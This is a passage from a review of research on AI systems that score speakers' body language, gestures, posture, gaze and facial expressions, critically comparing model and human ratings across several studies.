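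A model without video can agree with people who saw the video about as well as they agree with one another. But the skills scored were Empower, Be Explicit and Empathize, which a clinician exercises largely through words. The transcript includes statements such as "this must be frightening for you", even though it omits the kind face a rater may notice. None of the three skills is a score for gesture or posture. The model's correlation was weakest for Be Explicit, at 0.43, compared with 0.67 for Empathize and 0.80 for Empower. Being explicit seems the most verbal of the three, so the lack of video is unlikely to explain the weak result, and Hasan and colleagues do not know what caused it.

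Two choices probably raised the headline agreement somewhat. Hasan and colleagues picked GPT-5.4 from ten combinations of model and reasoning setting by comparing them on these same conversations. They also rescaled each rater's scores to a common range, which removes much of the difference in strictness that would otherwise lower this form of intraclass correlation. Neither effect seems large enough to overturn the result.

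The older GPT-4.1 correlated with the human average at 0.774, GPT-5.4 at 0.759, and GPT-5.4 with longer reasoning at 0.746. Neither the newer model nor more reasoning improved the correlation on this task, and noisy human scores may be part of the reason. More reasoning also can't help a model score posture when nothing in the speaker's words indicates how they stood.

A transcript-only system could sensibly mark gesture, posture and gaze as "not assessed" and still give useful scores for structure and wording. The practice platform *PolyPresentation* uses this label for any channel whose data are missing or unreliable.

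### Measuring movement before language models

Text-only models can do more if other software measures the body first. Developers built such software long before they had language models to process its output. *OpenOPAF* (Ochoa and Zhao, 2024) lists twelve systems from 2007 to 2019 that gave automatic feedback on presentations. Such systems generally record the speaker, extract body position and voice from the recording, calculate simple features from them (an open or closed posture, for example), and turn the features into an alert, a report or advice.

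Presentation Sensei (Japan, 2007) was the first comprehensive system of this type. Cicero followed in 2013 with a virtual audience that reacted to the speaker. Around 2015, several groups used the Microsoft Kinect, a depth camera that outputs the positions of the speaker's joints. RAP (Ecuador, published in 2018) replaced the Kinect with an ordinary webcam and neural networks that locate the body in the picture, which made the equipment much cheaper.

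RAP also has the best evidence that such feedback helps. In a controlled experiment with 180 student presenters, 85 of whom used the system, experts rated the users' presentations significantly higher. The three other evaluations that Ochoa and Zhao found had 30, 9 and 12 participants and mixed results. Eye contact seemed easy to improve in a few sessions, while filled pauses ("um", "er") were harder to reduce. These experiments test whether feedback helps people learn, not whether the scoring is accurate. A crude measurement that reminds students to look up could help them practice even if it were useless for grading.

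None of the twelve systems was in regular classroom use as far as Ochoa and Zhao knew, and outsiders could not readily obtain any of them. Their own system, OpenOPAF, is open source and analyses body language, gaze direction, voice and the amount of text on slides. *AISSA* (2026), a paper about a tool that assesses students' slides, describes OpenOPAF's feedback as rule-based and template-driven. Such a rule might print a prepared sentence about eye contact whenever the speaker looks at the audience for less than half of the talk. The same measurement always produces the same advice, and a teacher can inspect the rule, but the advice does not depend on what the speaker was saying at the time.

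PIAS, the Persian system, computes its index with an openly specified formula, a weighted combination of 12 components with weights fixed in advance. Only two components, the number of gestures and their rate, concern the body, and the other ten describe the voice. Two people checked the gesture counts by hand, so the study does not test pose tracking. Hosseini-Kivanani and colleagues also call the rating session a "listening experiment", which leaves it unclear whether the instructors saw the gestures. The index's strong correlation with expert ratings may therefore come more from the voice components than from the gesture components.

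A separate program in the same study used the measurements to classify each talk as seated, standing or gesture-encouraged. With gesture data alone, it classified 15 of 33 talks correctly, compared with about 11 expected by guessing. It got 17 right with voice data alone and 21 with both. Gesture counts evidently added some information to the voice data, though the gain was four talks.

### SapienAI, step by step

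Language models were first used in presentation coaching mainly for speech and content. *A Survey of Automated Presentation Coaching* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 system in which ChatGPT writes practice questions for a speaker, and PresentCoach, a 2025 system that generates a model presentation and compares the learner's recording with it. The survey's five dimensions are pronunciation, word stress, prosody, pacing and faithfulness to the content. It deliberately leaves out systems that coach only gesture.

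SapienAI, the system that Harsh and colleagues built, puts movement into the text that the model reads. They recorded 20 undergraduates explaining a technical idea for about two minutes in front of four non-technical listeners. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Speech recognition produces a transcript, and a program cuts it into ten-second blocks.
2. MediaPipe, a pose-tracking library, locates both wrists in the video frames. This gives a curve for each wrist's horizontal position over time and another for its vertical position.
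3. A program finds the peaks and valleys in these curves. If both wrists reach a peak at the same moment, it labels the movement "unified", and otherwise "unilateral". The area under the peak, which reflects how far the arm moved and for how long, determines a size label of "normal", "medium" or "high".
4. Other labels record whether the speaker stood upright, whether the arms were crossed, whether the hands were open or overlapping, how the voice changed, and which emotion face-analysis software assigned to the expression.
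5. The prompt combines these blocks with one rubric item and a list of what the labels supposedly mean. Crossed arms, for instance, stand for defensiveness or reservation.
6. The language model returns a score from 0 to 4 and a brief reason.

For each item, the model gets only the data that Harsh and colleagues considered relevant. For eight of the twelve items, such as organisation and word choice, it gets just the transcript. It also gets voice labels for the item on vocal expression, and movement and face labels for the one on nonverbal behaviour. For two new items, on emphasis and emotional resonance, it gets all the data.

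Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed best with the human graders, with a weighted kappa of 0.41 averaged over the twelve items. Nine of those items used no movement data, so the average is not a result about body language. The paper plots the kappa for the nonverbal item in a chart but does not state it in the text, and the average is consistent with a wide range of values. The other eleven items would need to average 0.45 if the nonverbal kappa were zero and 0.37 if it were 0.80, and both are plausible.

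For vocal expression, the text gives values of 0.45 for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 0.29 for GPT-4o mini, 0.11 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.09 for o1-mini. All four models had the same labels, so measurement errors alone cannot explain the differences. Some models made better use of the labels, or happened to apply the rubric more as the graders did. With only 20 students, each value is imprecise, and choosing the best of four models on the same students tends to overstate how well that model performs. All four models are now old, and a current one might interpret the labels better, but it would still have only the information the labels contain.

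### What the labels leave out

The nonverbal item in SapienAI's rubric covers several behaviours, and the software measures only some of them.

| Part of the nonverbal item | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Posture | Upright or not upright; arms crossed or uncrossed |
| Gestures | Direction, size relative to the speaker's other gestures, use of one or both hands, open or closed hands |
| Eye contact | No gaze data |
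| Reliance on notes | No direct data; at most a hint in the transcript |

The model must still give one score for the whole item. If the graders marked a student down for reading from notes, the model could match their score only by inferring this from other evidence, perhaps stilted wording. So even a system that measures movement can still rely on the transcript as a proxy, and the final score doesn't show which part is based on measurement.

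The labels also don't record when each gesture occurs. In one of the published examples, a student speaks 24 words in ten seconds about the trade-off between accuracy and energy use, and the labels list three horizontal and five vertical gestures. The model can tell that the student gestured during that sentence, but not on which words. Yet to score the item on emphasis, the model must judge whether the speaker used voice and gesture to stress the key points. Adding a time to each gesture and each word would be a simple improvement, since the wrist curves can supply the gesture times and the speech recognition can supply the word times.

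The most serious weakness is in the size labels, because SapienAI ranks each gesture only against the same speaker's other gestures. It labels the smallest quarter "normal", the middle half "medium" and the largest quarter "high". Suppose one student makes eight gestures of equal duration, in which the hands move 1, 2, 3, up to 8 centimetres. Another makes eight that range from 10 to 80 centimetres in steps of ten. Both students get two "normal" labels, four "medium" and two "high", so the model cannot distinguish them by gesture size, even though the first barely moved.

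Wrist positions are measured in pixels, so a student who stands closer to the camera appears to make larger gestures. Ranking gestures within each speaker removes this effect, but it also removes the real differences between students that a delivery score is supposed to capture. Dividing each movement by the speaker's shoulder width or height would correct most of the camera effect and keep those differences. The paper also mentions no minimum size for a peak to count as a gesture. Pose tracking always has some jitter, so without a minimum, a still hand could produce a list of gestures, about a quarter of them rated "high".

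### The motionless hands

This makes it harder to explain the score of the student with still, overlapping hands, to whom Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a 1 and the human graders gave a 3. The low score more likely came from the separate label for hands that lie on top of each other than from the size labels, since the ranking could make even tiny movements look large. If so, the system detected the stillness only because the hands overlapped, and the label would not have applied to a speaker who held both hands still at the sides.

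Harsh and colleagues give two possible explanations for the disagreements between their system and the graders. The model may sometimes hallucinate, adding or misinterpreting details. Or it may do better than people, because it follows many behaviours through every frame and a human grader cannot. They apply the second explanation to the disagreement about the motionless hands.

On that reading, Gemini gets credit for work that MediaPipe did. Gemini received only a short list of mostly coarse labels for every ten seconds, not the frames themselves. MediaPipe may well have tracked the hands more closely than the graders did, but the item also covered posture and eye contact, so the graders' score of 3 is still defensible. A new panel could resolve this by rating the student's gestures, posture and eye contact separately.

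### Letting a model write the feedback

Language models may be more useful for explaining measurements than for scoring them. An earlier project at the same university suggests why this use is appealing, but also how little the usual tests establish. For *AI-Driven Multimodal System for Enhancing Non-Verbal Communication in Public Speaking*, Prince and Siddharth filmed 11 engineering students introducing themselves. Software measured head position and facial expression, fixed thresholds turned the measurements into statistics, and Llama 3 evaluated the transcript. The students received the combined results as written feedback.

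Five evaluators rated this feedback and comments from two professors on clarity, specificity, comprehensiveness and personalisation, without knowing which was which. The system averaged 4.41 out of 5 and the professors 3.20. The gap was largest for comprehensiveness (4.82 against 3.14) and smallest for personalisation, or how well the comments suited the individual student (3.82 against 3.41). Nobody rated whether the comments were true. A detailed paragraph about a student's wandering gaze could score well on three of these criteria, and perhaps all four, even if the student had looked at the camera throughout. Software can write at length about every measurement and a busy professor will not, so one would expect roughly this result whether or not the measurements were right.

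Suen and Hung divide the work differently in their 2026 tutoring system. A decision-tree model scores measurements of the speaker's face, gaze, voice and words. A dashboard displays the scores, and a conversational tutor turns them into advice for the next practice session. Because the tutor doesn't set the scores, a change in its wording cannot change them, and a teacher can check them against the experts' ratings without judging the tutor's writing. A bad measurement can still mislead the learner, because the tutor would explain it as fluently as a good one.

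The PIAS project plans a similar step. Hosseini-Kivanani and colleagues suggest that a low gesture rate could lead to a comment encouraging deliberate hand movements at moments of emphasis. They have not yet tested whether such comments improve later talks. The rate measures only how often the speaker gestured, so choosing the moments would also require the transcript, with each gesture matched to the words spoken with it.

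## Recognising gestures, posture and gaze in video

A model that receives pictures of a speaker must still recognise what the speaker is doing. This step, called cue detection, determines whether a particular cue occurs in a recording and sometimes when it occurs. The quality of the cue is measured separately, by the delivery score.

Some cues are much harder to detect than others. A slouch that lasts a minute shows in almost any frame, but a model can recognise a nod or a sweep of the hand only by comparing frames. To detect eye contact, the model has to work out where the speaker is looking and who is there. In a recorded talk the audience often sits behind the camera, so the model can use only the direction of the speaker's head and eyes. The meaning of a gesture can also depend on the words. Two hands moving apart may show how large something is or only mark the rhythm of the sentence.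 A model can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another, so a single accuracy figure for "body language" is not very informative.

### Four students, two views and four frame rates

The classroom experiment by Zhou and colleagues covers positions, movements and relations in one recording. A 360-degree camera filmed four university students working on a task about planetary motion around a table with two laptops and some worksheets. The researchers cut the first 20 minutes into 121 ten-second clips. Two trained annotators independently marked which of eleven behaviours were visible at any point in each clip, and their kappa was above 0.75 for every category of behaviour.

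Molmo2-8B then answered the same questions. It received each clip either in a front view, which showed faces and upper bodies, or in a view from above, which showed the table and the students' positions around it. The researchers tried one, two, three and four frames per second for both views.

They report F1 and accuracy, which both depend heavily on how common a behaviour is. If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of the clips, a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of *p* and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2*p* / (1 + *p*). Leaning forward occurs in 104 of the 121 clips, so this program would score an F1 of 0.92 for it without using the video. The table shows this baseline beside the model's results and their range over the four frame rates.

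| Behaviour | Clips that contain it | F1 of always answering "yes" | Molmo2-8B, front view | Molmo2-8B, from above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the worksheet | 110 | 0.95 | 0.95–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
| Leaning forward | 104 | 0.92 | 0.80–0.94 | 0.92–0.93 |
| Looking at the laptop | 84 | 0.82 | 0.17–0.30 | 0.84–0.93 |
| Using the laptop | 74 | 0.76 | 0.59–0.67 | 0.89–0.90 |
| Leaning toward a neighbour | 64 | 0.69 | 0.00–0.17 | 0.00–0.06 |
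| Gesture | 26 | 0.35 | 0.12–0.31 | 0.21–0.39 |
| Nodding | 21 | 0.30 | 0.00–0.09 | 0.00–0.36 |
| Looking at another student | 20 | 0.28 | at most 0.23 | 0.17–0.40 |

Molmo2-8B's scores of 0.92 to 0.93 for leaning forward only match the baseline. The model may well have recognised the posture, but the experiment could hardly show it with only 17 clips in which nobody leaned forward. The laptop results are better evidence, because in clips filmed from above the model was right about laptop use 86% to 88% of the time, whereas always answering "yes" would be right 61% of the time.

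Accuracy is misleading in the opposite direction for rare behaviours. Molmo2-8B correctly judged whether people nodded in 82% to 83% of clips filmed from the front, but a program that always answers "no" would do equally well. The F1 for nodding reached 0.36 in one condition and was at or near zero in the others. The model almost never reported leaning toward a neighbour, although it occurred in more than half of the clips.

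Zhou and colleagues conclude that the model detects behaviour involving objects more reliably than behaviour involving other people, because a laptop is a familiar object, while social behaviour has to be inferred from several people. This explanation fits the results for gaze and for leaning toward a neighbour, but it is less convincing for nodding, which involves only one person. Nods are probably harder to detect because they are small and quick, and barely change the outline of the head when seen from above.

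Extra frames improved gesture detection in the front view, where F1 rose from 0.12 at one frame a second to 0.31 at four. These scores and the reported accuracy imply that the model found about two of the 26 clips with a gesture at the lowest rate and about six at the highest. In the view from above, the model did best at two frames a second, finding about 11 of the 26 but also reporting gestures in about 20 clips that had none. Extra frames made leaning forward harder to detect in the front view, where F1 fell from 0.94 at two frames a second to 0.80 at four. Zhou and colleagues suggest that many near-identical frames dilute the model's attention, though the experiment did not test this.

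The prompt may also have lowered the scores. It instructed the model to answer "no" whenever a behaviour was ambiguous, partly hidden or too subtle to identify with confidence, as many nods are. A more permissive instruction might raise the F1 for rare cues without improving the model's perception.

The results come from one group of four people, so it is unclear how much they depend on the seating, the task or the way these people move. The researchers chose the group because the picture was clear and everyone stayed fairly visible, so an ordinary classroom could be harder to analyse, though a lone presenter who fills the frame could be easier. The results also come from one small open model, used with a single set of prompts and no extra training, and do not represent the much larger models that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic now offer.

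### Nine postures in single frames

In *Utilizing Multimodal Large Language Models for Video Analysis of Posture*, Whitehead, Nguyen and Järvelä (2025) tested GPT-4o, OpenAI's main multimodal model of 2024, on still pictures, which show position but not movement. They filmed 52 trainee teachers working in 14 small groups on an hour-long physics task. Software cut each person out of one frame per second, and GPT-4o listed which of nine postures and hand positions applied to each crop. They compared its labels with a human rater's on 1,312 randomly chosen frames. They also compared two human raters with each other and two runs of the model with each other.

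| Label | Kappa, model and human | Kappa, two humans | Kappa, two runs of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Standing | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Hand near the face | 0.81 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Using mouse or keyboard | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Holding a task-related object | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.96 |
| Hands touching each other | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| Hands resting on lap | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
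| Arms resting on table | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Leaning on table | 0.33 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

GPT-4o distinguished sitting from standing almost as reliably as a person. It was much worse at identifying where the arms and hands were resting. The two human raters agreed closely, so noisy labels cannot explain this. The model's two runs also agreed closely with each other. For arms on the table, kappa was 0.89 between the two runs but 0.35 between the model and the human rater, so the model mostly repeated the same mistakes.

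The choice of measure also matters for leaning on the table. The model and the human disagreed on only 36 of the 1,312 frames, an exact agreement of 97%. But few people leaned on the table, and on those few frames the two often differed. Across all nine labels, the model's description differed from the human's in at least one respect in 851 frames, or 65%. A teacher who wanted a full account of a student's posture would therefore have found a possible error in most frames.

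The choice of labels probably favours the model. Whitehead and colleagues began with about 30 possible categories and reduced them to nine, partly by grouping similar ones and partly by running pilot tests to see which the model could interpret accurately.

They also examined 90 of the disagreements and found causes that a developer can address. Sometimes another person's arm reached into the crop and GPT-4o attributed it to the wrong person. Sometimes the crop cut off the legs, so a seated person seemed to be standing. Other errors came from loose definitions, because the prompt did not say which of the many ways to rest an arm on a table count. A recording of a single speaker avoids the stray arms, but a lectern also hides the legs.

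### Removing the surroundings

A model can work out what someone is doing from a nearby object, such as a laptop on the table, while learning little from the person's body. *Can Vision Language Models Understand Mimed Actions?* (Cho, Lin and colleagues, 2025) removed such clues by using mime. Motion-capture equipment recorded two actors miming actions such as playing the violin or shooting a basketball. The researchers transferred the movements to an animated character on a blank background, which gave 86 clips. Sixty people and six models were asked to identify the actions, either by choosing from four options or by naming the action freely.

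| Test | Humans | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four options, blank background (chance is 25%) | 99.6% | 52.3% | 41.9% |
| Free answer, blank background | 89.5% | 19.8% | 11.6% |
| Free answer, matching background | 89.2% | 51.2% | 39.5% |
| Free answer, misleading background | 93.4% | 12.8% | 3.5% |

The movements are identical in all these rows, and only the background and the question format change. The background hardly affected people, but it had a large effect on the models. A matching background, such as a basketball court behind the mimed shot, more than doubled their accuracy. A misleading one reduced it. For example, Gemini 1.5 Flash mistook a climber in front of a concert hall for an orchestra conductor. On real footage of the same actions, with the objects and settings present, all six models scored almost perfectly on the four-option test, although some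 of that footage may have been in their training data.

Cho and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Flash to describe each movement before naming it. With the blank background, its description was only partly correct in 54% of cases and entirely wrong in 16%. In another 13%, it described the movement correctly but drew the wrong conclusion. The model therefore had much more trouble perceiving what the body did than interpreting it.

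In a lecture hall, the stage, slides and microphone suggest a person who faces an audience and gestures while talking. A model that relies on the setting could therefore report such behaviour in a speaker who stands still. The mime experiment makes this risk plausible but does not test it. It also used animated figures, which may resemble a model's training data less than film does.

Both of these models are small and date from 2024, and simple prompting improved some results. Three worked examples raised GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 41.9% to 74.4% when it chose from four options. Its accuracy in free answers did not improve (11.6% without the examples and 9.3% with them), so the examples seem to have helped it choose between the options more than recognise the movement.

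*Evaluating Point-Light Biological Motion in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) removed the body's appearance as well, using clips that show only a handful of moving dots, each marking a joint, with no outline, clothing or face. People quite easily recognise actions such as walking or dancing from the dots' movement alone. The task was to choose the right label from three for each of 158 clips of single actors, so guessing would give 33%. Two human raters averaged about 93%. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 each scored 41%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 29%. With 158 clips, the 95% interval around 41% runs from about 33% to 49%, so these models are close to chance.

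These were leading models in 2025, so the result seems more damaging than the mime scores, but each model received only eight consecutive frames of 128 by 128 pixels. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, that is about a quarter of a second, in which a person sweeping a floor hardly moves. Gemini received the eight frames as tiles in one picture. Unless the two human raters were restricted to the same eight frames, the gap between them and the models reflects how much each saw as well as how well each understood it. The experiment shows that these models could not reconstruct an action from so little joint movement, but not how they would do with a whole clip.

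This also matters to developers who may want to protect students' privacy by sending a model stick figures drawn from pose tracking instead of the video. Stick figures are more like the dots than like film, so a model that can interpret ordinary video may not be able to interpret them.

### Linking a gesture to its meaning

Researchers distinguish several types of gesture. Beat gestures follow the rhythm of speech and carry no content. Iconic gestures depict something, as when a speaker moves their hands in a circle to show a revolving door. Deictic gestures point to something. Emblems, such as a thumbs-up, have a fixed meaning even without words. To judge whether a speaker's gestures support the message, a model has to tell these types apart and match each gesture to the right part of the sentence.

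In *Understanding Co-speech Gestures in-the-wild*, Hegde, Prajwal and colleagues (2025) tested whether a system could find the moment at which a speaker gestured a particular word, given a short clip, the accompanying sentence and the word. They selected 500 clips by hand in which a word clearly had a gesture. Their own system, JEGAL, was trained on about 720 hours of video of nearly 7,000 speakers, with the faces masked so that it could not read lips. It found the right moment for 63.0% of the words, compared with 60.4% when it had the transcript but no sound and 40.4% when it had sound but no transcript.

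Two general video-and-language systems, Clip4Clip and LanguageBind, scored 7.6% and 9.1% without extra training, and about 15% after training on the same videos as JEGAL. Both turn a video and a text into lists of numbers and measure how similar the lists are. They are not chat models, so their scores don't indicate how Gemini would answer the same question. The comparison mainly shows that a system can be good with video in general without being good at this task. JEGAL's 63% is for clear gestures. Most words in an ordinary talk have no gesture of their own, and a system that scores emphasis also has to detect when a word has none.

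A more recent paper, *Semantic Motion Anchors* (Suresh, Abootorabi and colleagues, 2026), tested GPT-5.4's descriptions of speakers' gestures. Software first divided pose data into segments of eight frames and used fixed rules to describe the movement in each, in phrases such as "right hand rises to chest level with an open palm". From these phrases and the transcript, without the video, GPT-5.4 wrote one or two sentences about what the speaker's hands did and what the gesture conveyed. An expert then rated, from 1 to 5, how well 100 of these descriptions matched reference descriptions by human annotators.

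Half the clips came from TED talks and half from BEAT2, a set of studio motion-capture recordings. Ratings for the physical form of the gesture averaged 3.75 on TED and 3.77 on BEAT2. Ratings for its purpose, such as emphasis, contrast or self-reference, averaged 4.48 on TED and 4.60 on BEAT2.

The transcript probably explains why a model can appear to understand gestures better than it can describe them. For example, a speaker who says "on the other hand" is drawing a contrast whatever their hands are doing. Suresh and colleagues found that ratings for purpose barely changed across four prompts, and they conclude that a gesture's intent can often be worked out from the words. A comparison with descriptions written from the transcript alone would show how much the movement contributed.

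Even the physical descriptions depend partly on the speech. The prompt instructed GPT-5.4 to trust the speech if it suggested a one-handed gesture but the measurements looked symmetrical, and to infer counting on the fingers if the speaker mentioned a number. These instructions are reasonable in this project because the finger data were unreliable and every clip contained a meaningful gesture. In an assessment they would be a serious fault, because a student who says "there are three reasons" with both hands in their pockets could get credit for counting on their fingers.

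*SafeGesture* (2026) shows most clearly that a model can recognise a gesture without interpreting it correctly. In this benchmark, models identify a hand gesture and choose the appropriate safety response for a given situation, across six categories of gesture and eight scenarios. GPT-4o recognised 98.4% of the gestures but chose the right response for only 53.3% of the items. Telling the models in words which gesture they were looking at raised their scores by at most 3.2 percentage points, so the main difficulty was working out what the gesture called for in that setting. Four of the five models also hardly ever used the option to report uncertainty. If an assistant never reports uncertainty, teachers can't use its answers to tell which observations to check.

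Safety responses differ greatly from rhetoric, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, a high score for naming gestures evidently does not guarantee that a model interprets them sensibly, and a study that reports only the naming score leaves interpretation, the harder task, untested.

### Systems built for the task

Developers can also train a system specifically to recognise bodily behaviour. MultiMediate, a series of research competitions on behaviour in group conversations, has published results for such systems since 2023. On its *Bodily Behaviour Recognition Leaderboard*, the organisers' baseline scored 0.563 and the best entry of 2023 scored 0.626. Two entries from 2024 reached 0.63. LVLM-HBA, a 2025 entry built on a large vision-language model, has the highest score, 0.65.

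The leading system therefore includes a language model, but it scores only 0.02 higher than the 2024 entries. The leaderboard labels its scores "accuracy", and they are not comparable with the F1 or kappa values from the classroom studies, which cover different behaviours and use different measures. The slow rise in scores suggests that recognising bodily behaviour in conversation is hard even for teams that train a system solely for that task.

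A specialised system can also fail on recordings unlike those it was trained on. Suresh and colleagues also built a system that searches a collection of recorded gestures for the one that originally accompanied a given sentence. On studio recordings like those in its training data, its first five suggestions out of 856 candidates included the right gesture 62.5% of the time. On TED talks, where software had estimated the movements from ordinary video, the figure was 0.5% out of 778 candidates for the best version that worked directly from the movement data, no better than picking at random. The motion data from the two kinds of recording differed so much that a simple classifier could tell them apart almost perfectly. A school that buys a specialised system should therefore test it on its own webcam recordings, even if the system performed well in the laboratory.

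### Weaknesses that have closed and weaknesses that remain

GPT-4o could already tell sitting from standing and recognise a small set of distinct hand gestures, with results close to perfect. It is reasonable to treat both problems as solved for clear pictures.

*SOMA* (2026), a benchmark from October 2026, found that multimodal models still lag behind people in understanding fine movement. Its 1,632 questions cover how a body is positioned, how it moves and in what order things happen. Its developers also published training data meant to narrow the gap. The videos are filmed from the viewpoint of the person who is moving, so much of the body is often out of sight. A presenter filmed from the front should be easier to follow. But the benchmark is recent enough to suggest that general progress in models has not yet solved the problem of understanding body movement.

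The poor results for nods, glances at other people and leaning toward a neighbour come from Molmo2-8B alone. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 may do considerably better, and anyone who wants to use them for these cues can test them on a few dozen labelled clips.

A stronger language model will not help if the system discards information about movement before the model receives it. *The Social Gaze of LLMs* (Liu, Rabbani and colleagues, 2025) reviews 176 studies that used language models to interpret human behaviour. In the most common design, software first reduces sound and video to transcripts or a few selected frames, and the language model reasons only about those.

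## Reading facial expression and emotion

If a speaker raises both eyebrows when someone in the audience asks a question, a model could report the movement ("brows raised"), the impression it makes ("looks surprised") or a feeling behind it ("is anxious"). Each of these reports needs different evidence, and a model that correctly identifies the raised eyebrows can still be wrong about the anxiety.

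### Movement, expression and feeling

The usual vocabulary for facial movement is the Facial Action Coding System, which the psychologists Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published in 1978. It divides visible facial movement into numbered action units, each produced by one muscle or a few muscles. Unit 1 raises the inner brow, unit 2 raises the outer brow, unit 4 lowers the brow and unit 12 pulls up the corners of the lips. Trained coders go through a video frame by frame and mark which units are active. The codes carry no emotional meaning, so coders mark unit 4 the same way whether the speaker is annoyed, concentrating or squinting at a slide.

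| Target | Example | Source of the reference answer | What a match shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facial movement | Action units 1 and 2 | Trained coders who mark frames | The model detected the movement |
| Expression label | "Looks surprised" | Observers' judgements, or the expression an actor had to pose | The model agrees with the observers or the instruction |
| Felt emotion | "Is anxious" | The speaker's own report, with weak support from measures such as heart rate | The model's guess fits what the speaker reported |

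Most "emotion recognition" datasets label people's expressions rather than what they felt. *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* (2025) calls these labels "apparent emotion" because annotators chose them and the true emotion is often unknown.

Observers also disagree about which emotions a face appears to show. Hallmen, Deuser and colleagues (2026), in *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models*, used 2,500 computer-generated portraits that four psychology experts had rated on 40 emotions. The weighted kappa between two experts averaged only 0.20, rising to 0.47 for the five emotions with the most reliable ratings, which included elation, anger and surprise. For interest, which a teacher might well want to detect, the experts agreed no better than chance. A still picture is harder to judge than a talk, but a rating of how interested someone looks is a less reliable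 reference than a record of whether their brows are raised.

### How much a face reveals about feeling

Products that claim to detect emotion usually assume that each emotion has its own facial configuration, so software can infer the emotion from the face. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) call this the common view and review the evidence for it in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. The inference works only if the link between emotion and expression is both reliable (angry people usually scowl) and specific (people seldom scowl unless they are angry).

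The review covered anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in adults from different cultures, in infants and children, and in people blind from birth. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance. But they do so too inconsistently, and make the same faces too often at other times, for an expression to be a reliable sign of emotion. Expressions varied between cultures, between situations and between people in the same situation, and a scowl often conveyed something other than an emotion.

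Inferring an emotion from a facial expression can be more accurate than chance and still be wrong most of the time. Suppose that 20 of 100 speakers are anxious. Ten of them frown, and so do 20 of the other 80, because they are concentrating or facing a bright light. A frown therefore raises the probability of anxiety from 20% to 33%. A program that reports anxiety whenever it detects a frown will be wrong in two thirds of those reports, and it will miss half of the anxious speakers.

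Context can completely change how people interpret a facial expression. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett shows a close-up of Serena Williams's face, triumphant after beating her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. The expression takes on a different emotional meaning once viewers know the occasion.

Other emotion researchers think faces are more informative than this suggests. Psychologist Jessica Tracy and her co-authors replied that most scientists consider facial expressions meaningful, even if they do not match six basic emotions one to one. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, they propose measuring the body, voice and head as well as the face, to capture responses such as an embarrassed smile.

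The two positions overlap. Barrett and colleagues accept that the links between expression and emotion exceed chance and that faces convey social information, and their critics accept that expressions do not map simply onto emotions. They disagree mainly about how much a richer set of measurements could reveal about what a person feels. The review focused on six emotions, which do not include anxiety or confidence, the states that matter most in public speaking.

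A rubric can still score how a speaker appears. If ten of twelve viewers think a speaker looks bored, the speaker has a problem, even if they find the topic fascinating. The Public Speaking Competence Rubric takes this approach at level 3, where the speaker "appears confident". The right reference for such an item is a panel of viewers who resemble the intended audience. A recording and a panel can support feedback such as "You frowned through most of the introduction, and viewers found it stern", but they can't support "You were anxious".

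### Detecting facial movements

Wu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Facial-R1*, compared models with human action-unit coding on DISFA and BP4D, two collections of facial video coded frame by frame. GPT-4o, which had no special training for the task, scored an F1 of 0.565 on DISFA and 0.595 on BP4D. Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from Alibaba, scored only 0.221 and 0.169. Facial-R1, which Wu and colleagues trained by rewarding it for naming the right action units and the right emotion, scored 0.731 and 0.674. A general model from 2024 could detect facial movements moderately well, and training on the task helped. But the faces in these collections fill much of the picture, and video of a speaker filmed from across a room shows far less facial detail.

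Brief movements seem to be harder. *Layered Director Notes for Facial Motion Generation* (2026), a paper on animating faces, used 24 silent clips rendered from written lists of facial events. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered 18% of the events, while tracking software combined with a program that converts its output into events recovered 59%.

The comparison favours the tracker, because the animation system had learned from labels that the same conversion program produced. Gemini's default sampling rate of one frame a second may also have hurt its results, since it would miss most blinks. The tracking method also did poorly on real video, with an F1 of 0.53 against human annotation. It did well on blinks (0.88) but reported many brow raises and squints that the annotators had not marked. Measuring the face first and passing the numbers to a text-only model therefore gives the model more facial events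 to work with, but some of those events never happened.

### Matching observers' labels

The broadest comparison of how well models label expressions is *Rethinking Facial Expression Recognition in the Era of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025). It tested 20 models on 11,072 face pictures from four established datasets. The models had to choose one label for each picture from a list of seven or eight, so guessing would be right 12.5% to 14.3% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 61.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.2%. Several models scored above 70% on the easier datasets, but the best reached only about 50% on the harder ones. Most models recognised happiness easily and almost always missed contempt.

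GPT-5 scored 23.2% and GPT-4o 22.9%. Zhang and colleagues found that both tended to answer "neutral" when a picture was blurry. Much smaller models handled the same pictures, so blur cannot be the whole explanation. Training that made the models less likely to label people's emotions would produce the same pattern.

GPT-4o did far better on NimStim, a set of clear photographs of posed expressions. EMHIC Global's *Can AI Read Human Emotions?*, a summary of that test, reports accuracy of 86% for GPT-4o, 84% for Gemini 2.0 Experimental and 74% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models often mistook fear for surprise. The gap between GPT-4o's scores of 23% and 86% is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how well a model reads faces.

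The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how well a model reads emotion from a face. Hallmen and colleagues used portraits from a benchmark whose developers had concluded that multimodal models were, on average, hardly better than guessing. One of its prompts required exactly 25 emotions for each face, so a model that detected only three had to list 22 it had not detected. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a weighted kappa of −0.001 on the five most reliable emotions with this prompt, and 0.432 with another that gave worked examples and set no fixed number.

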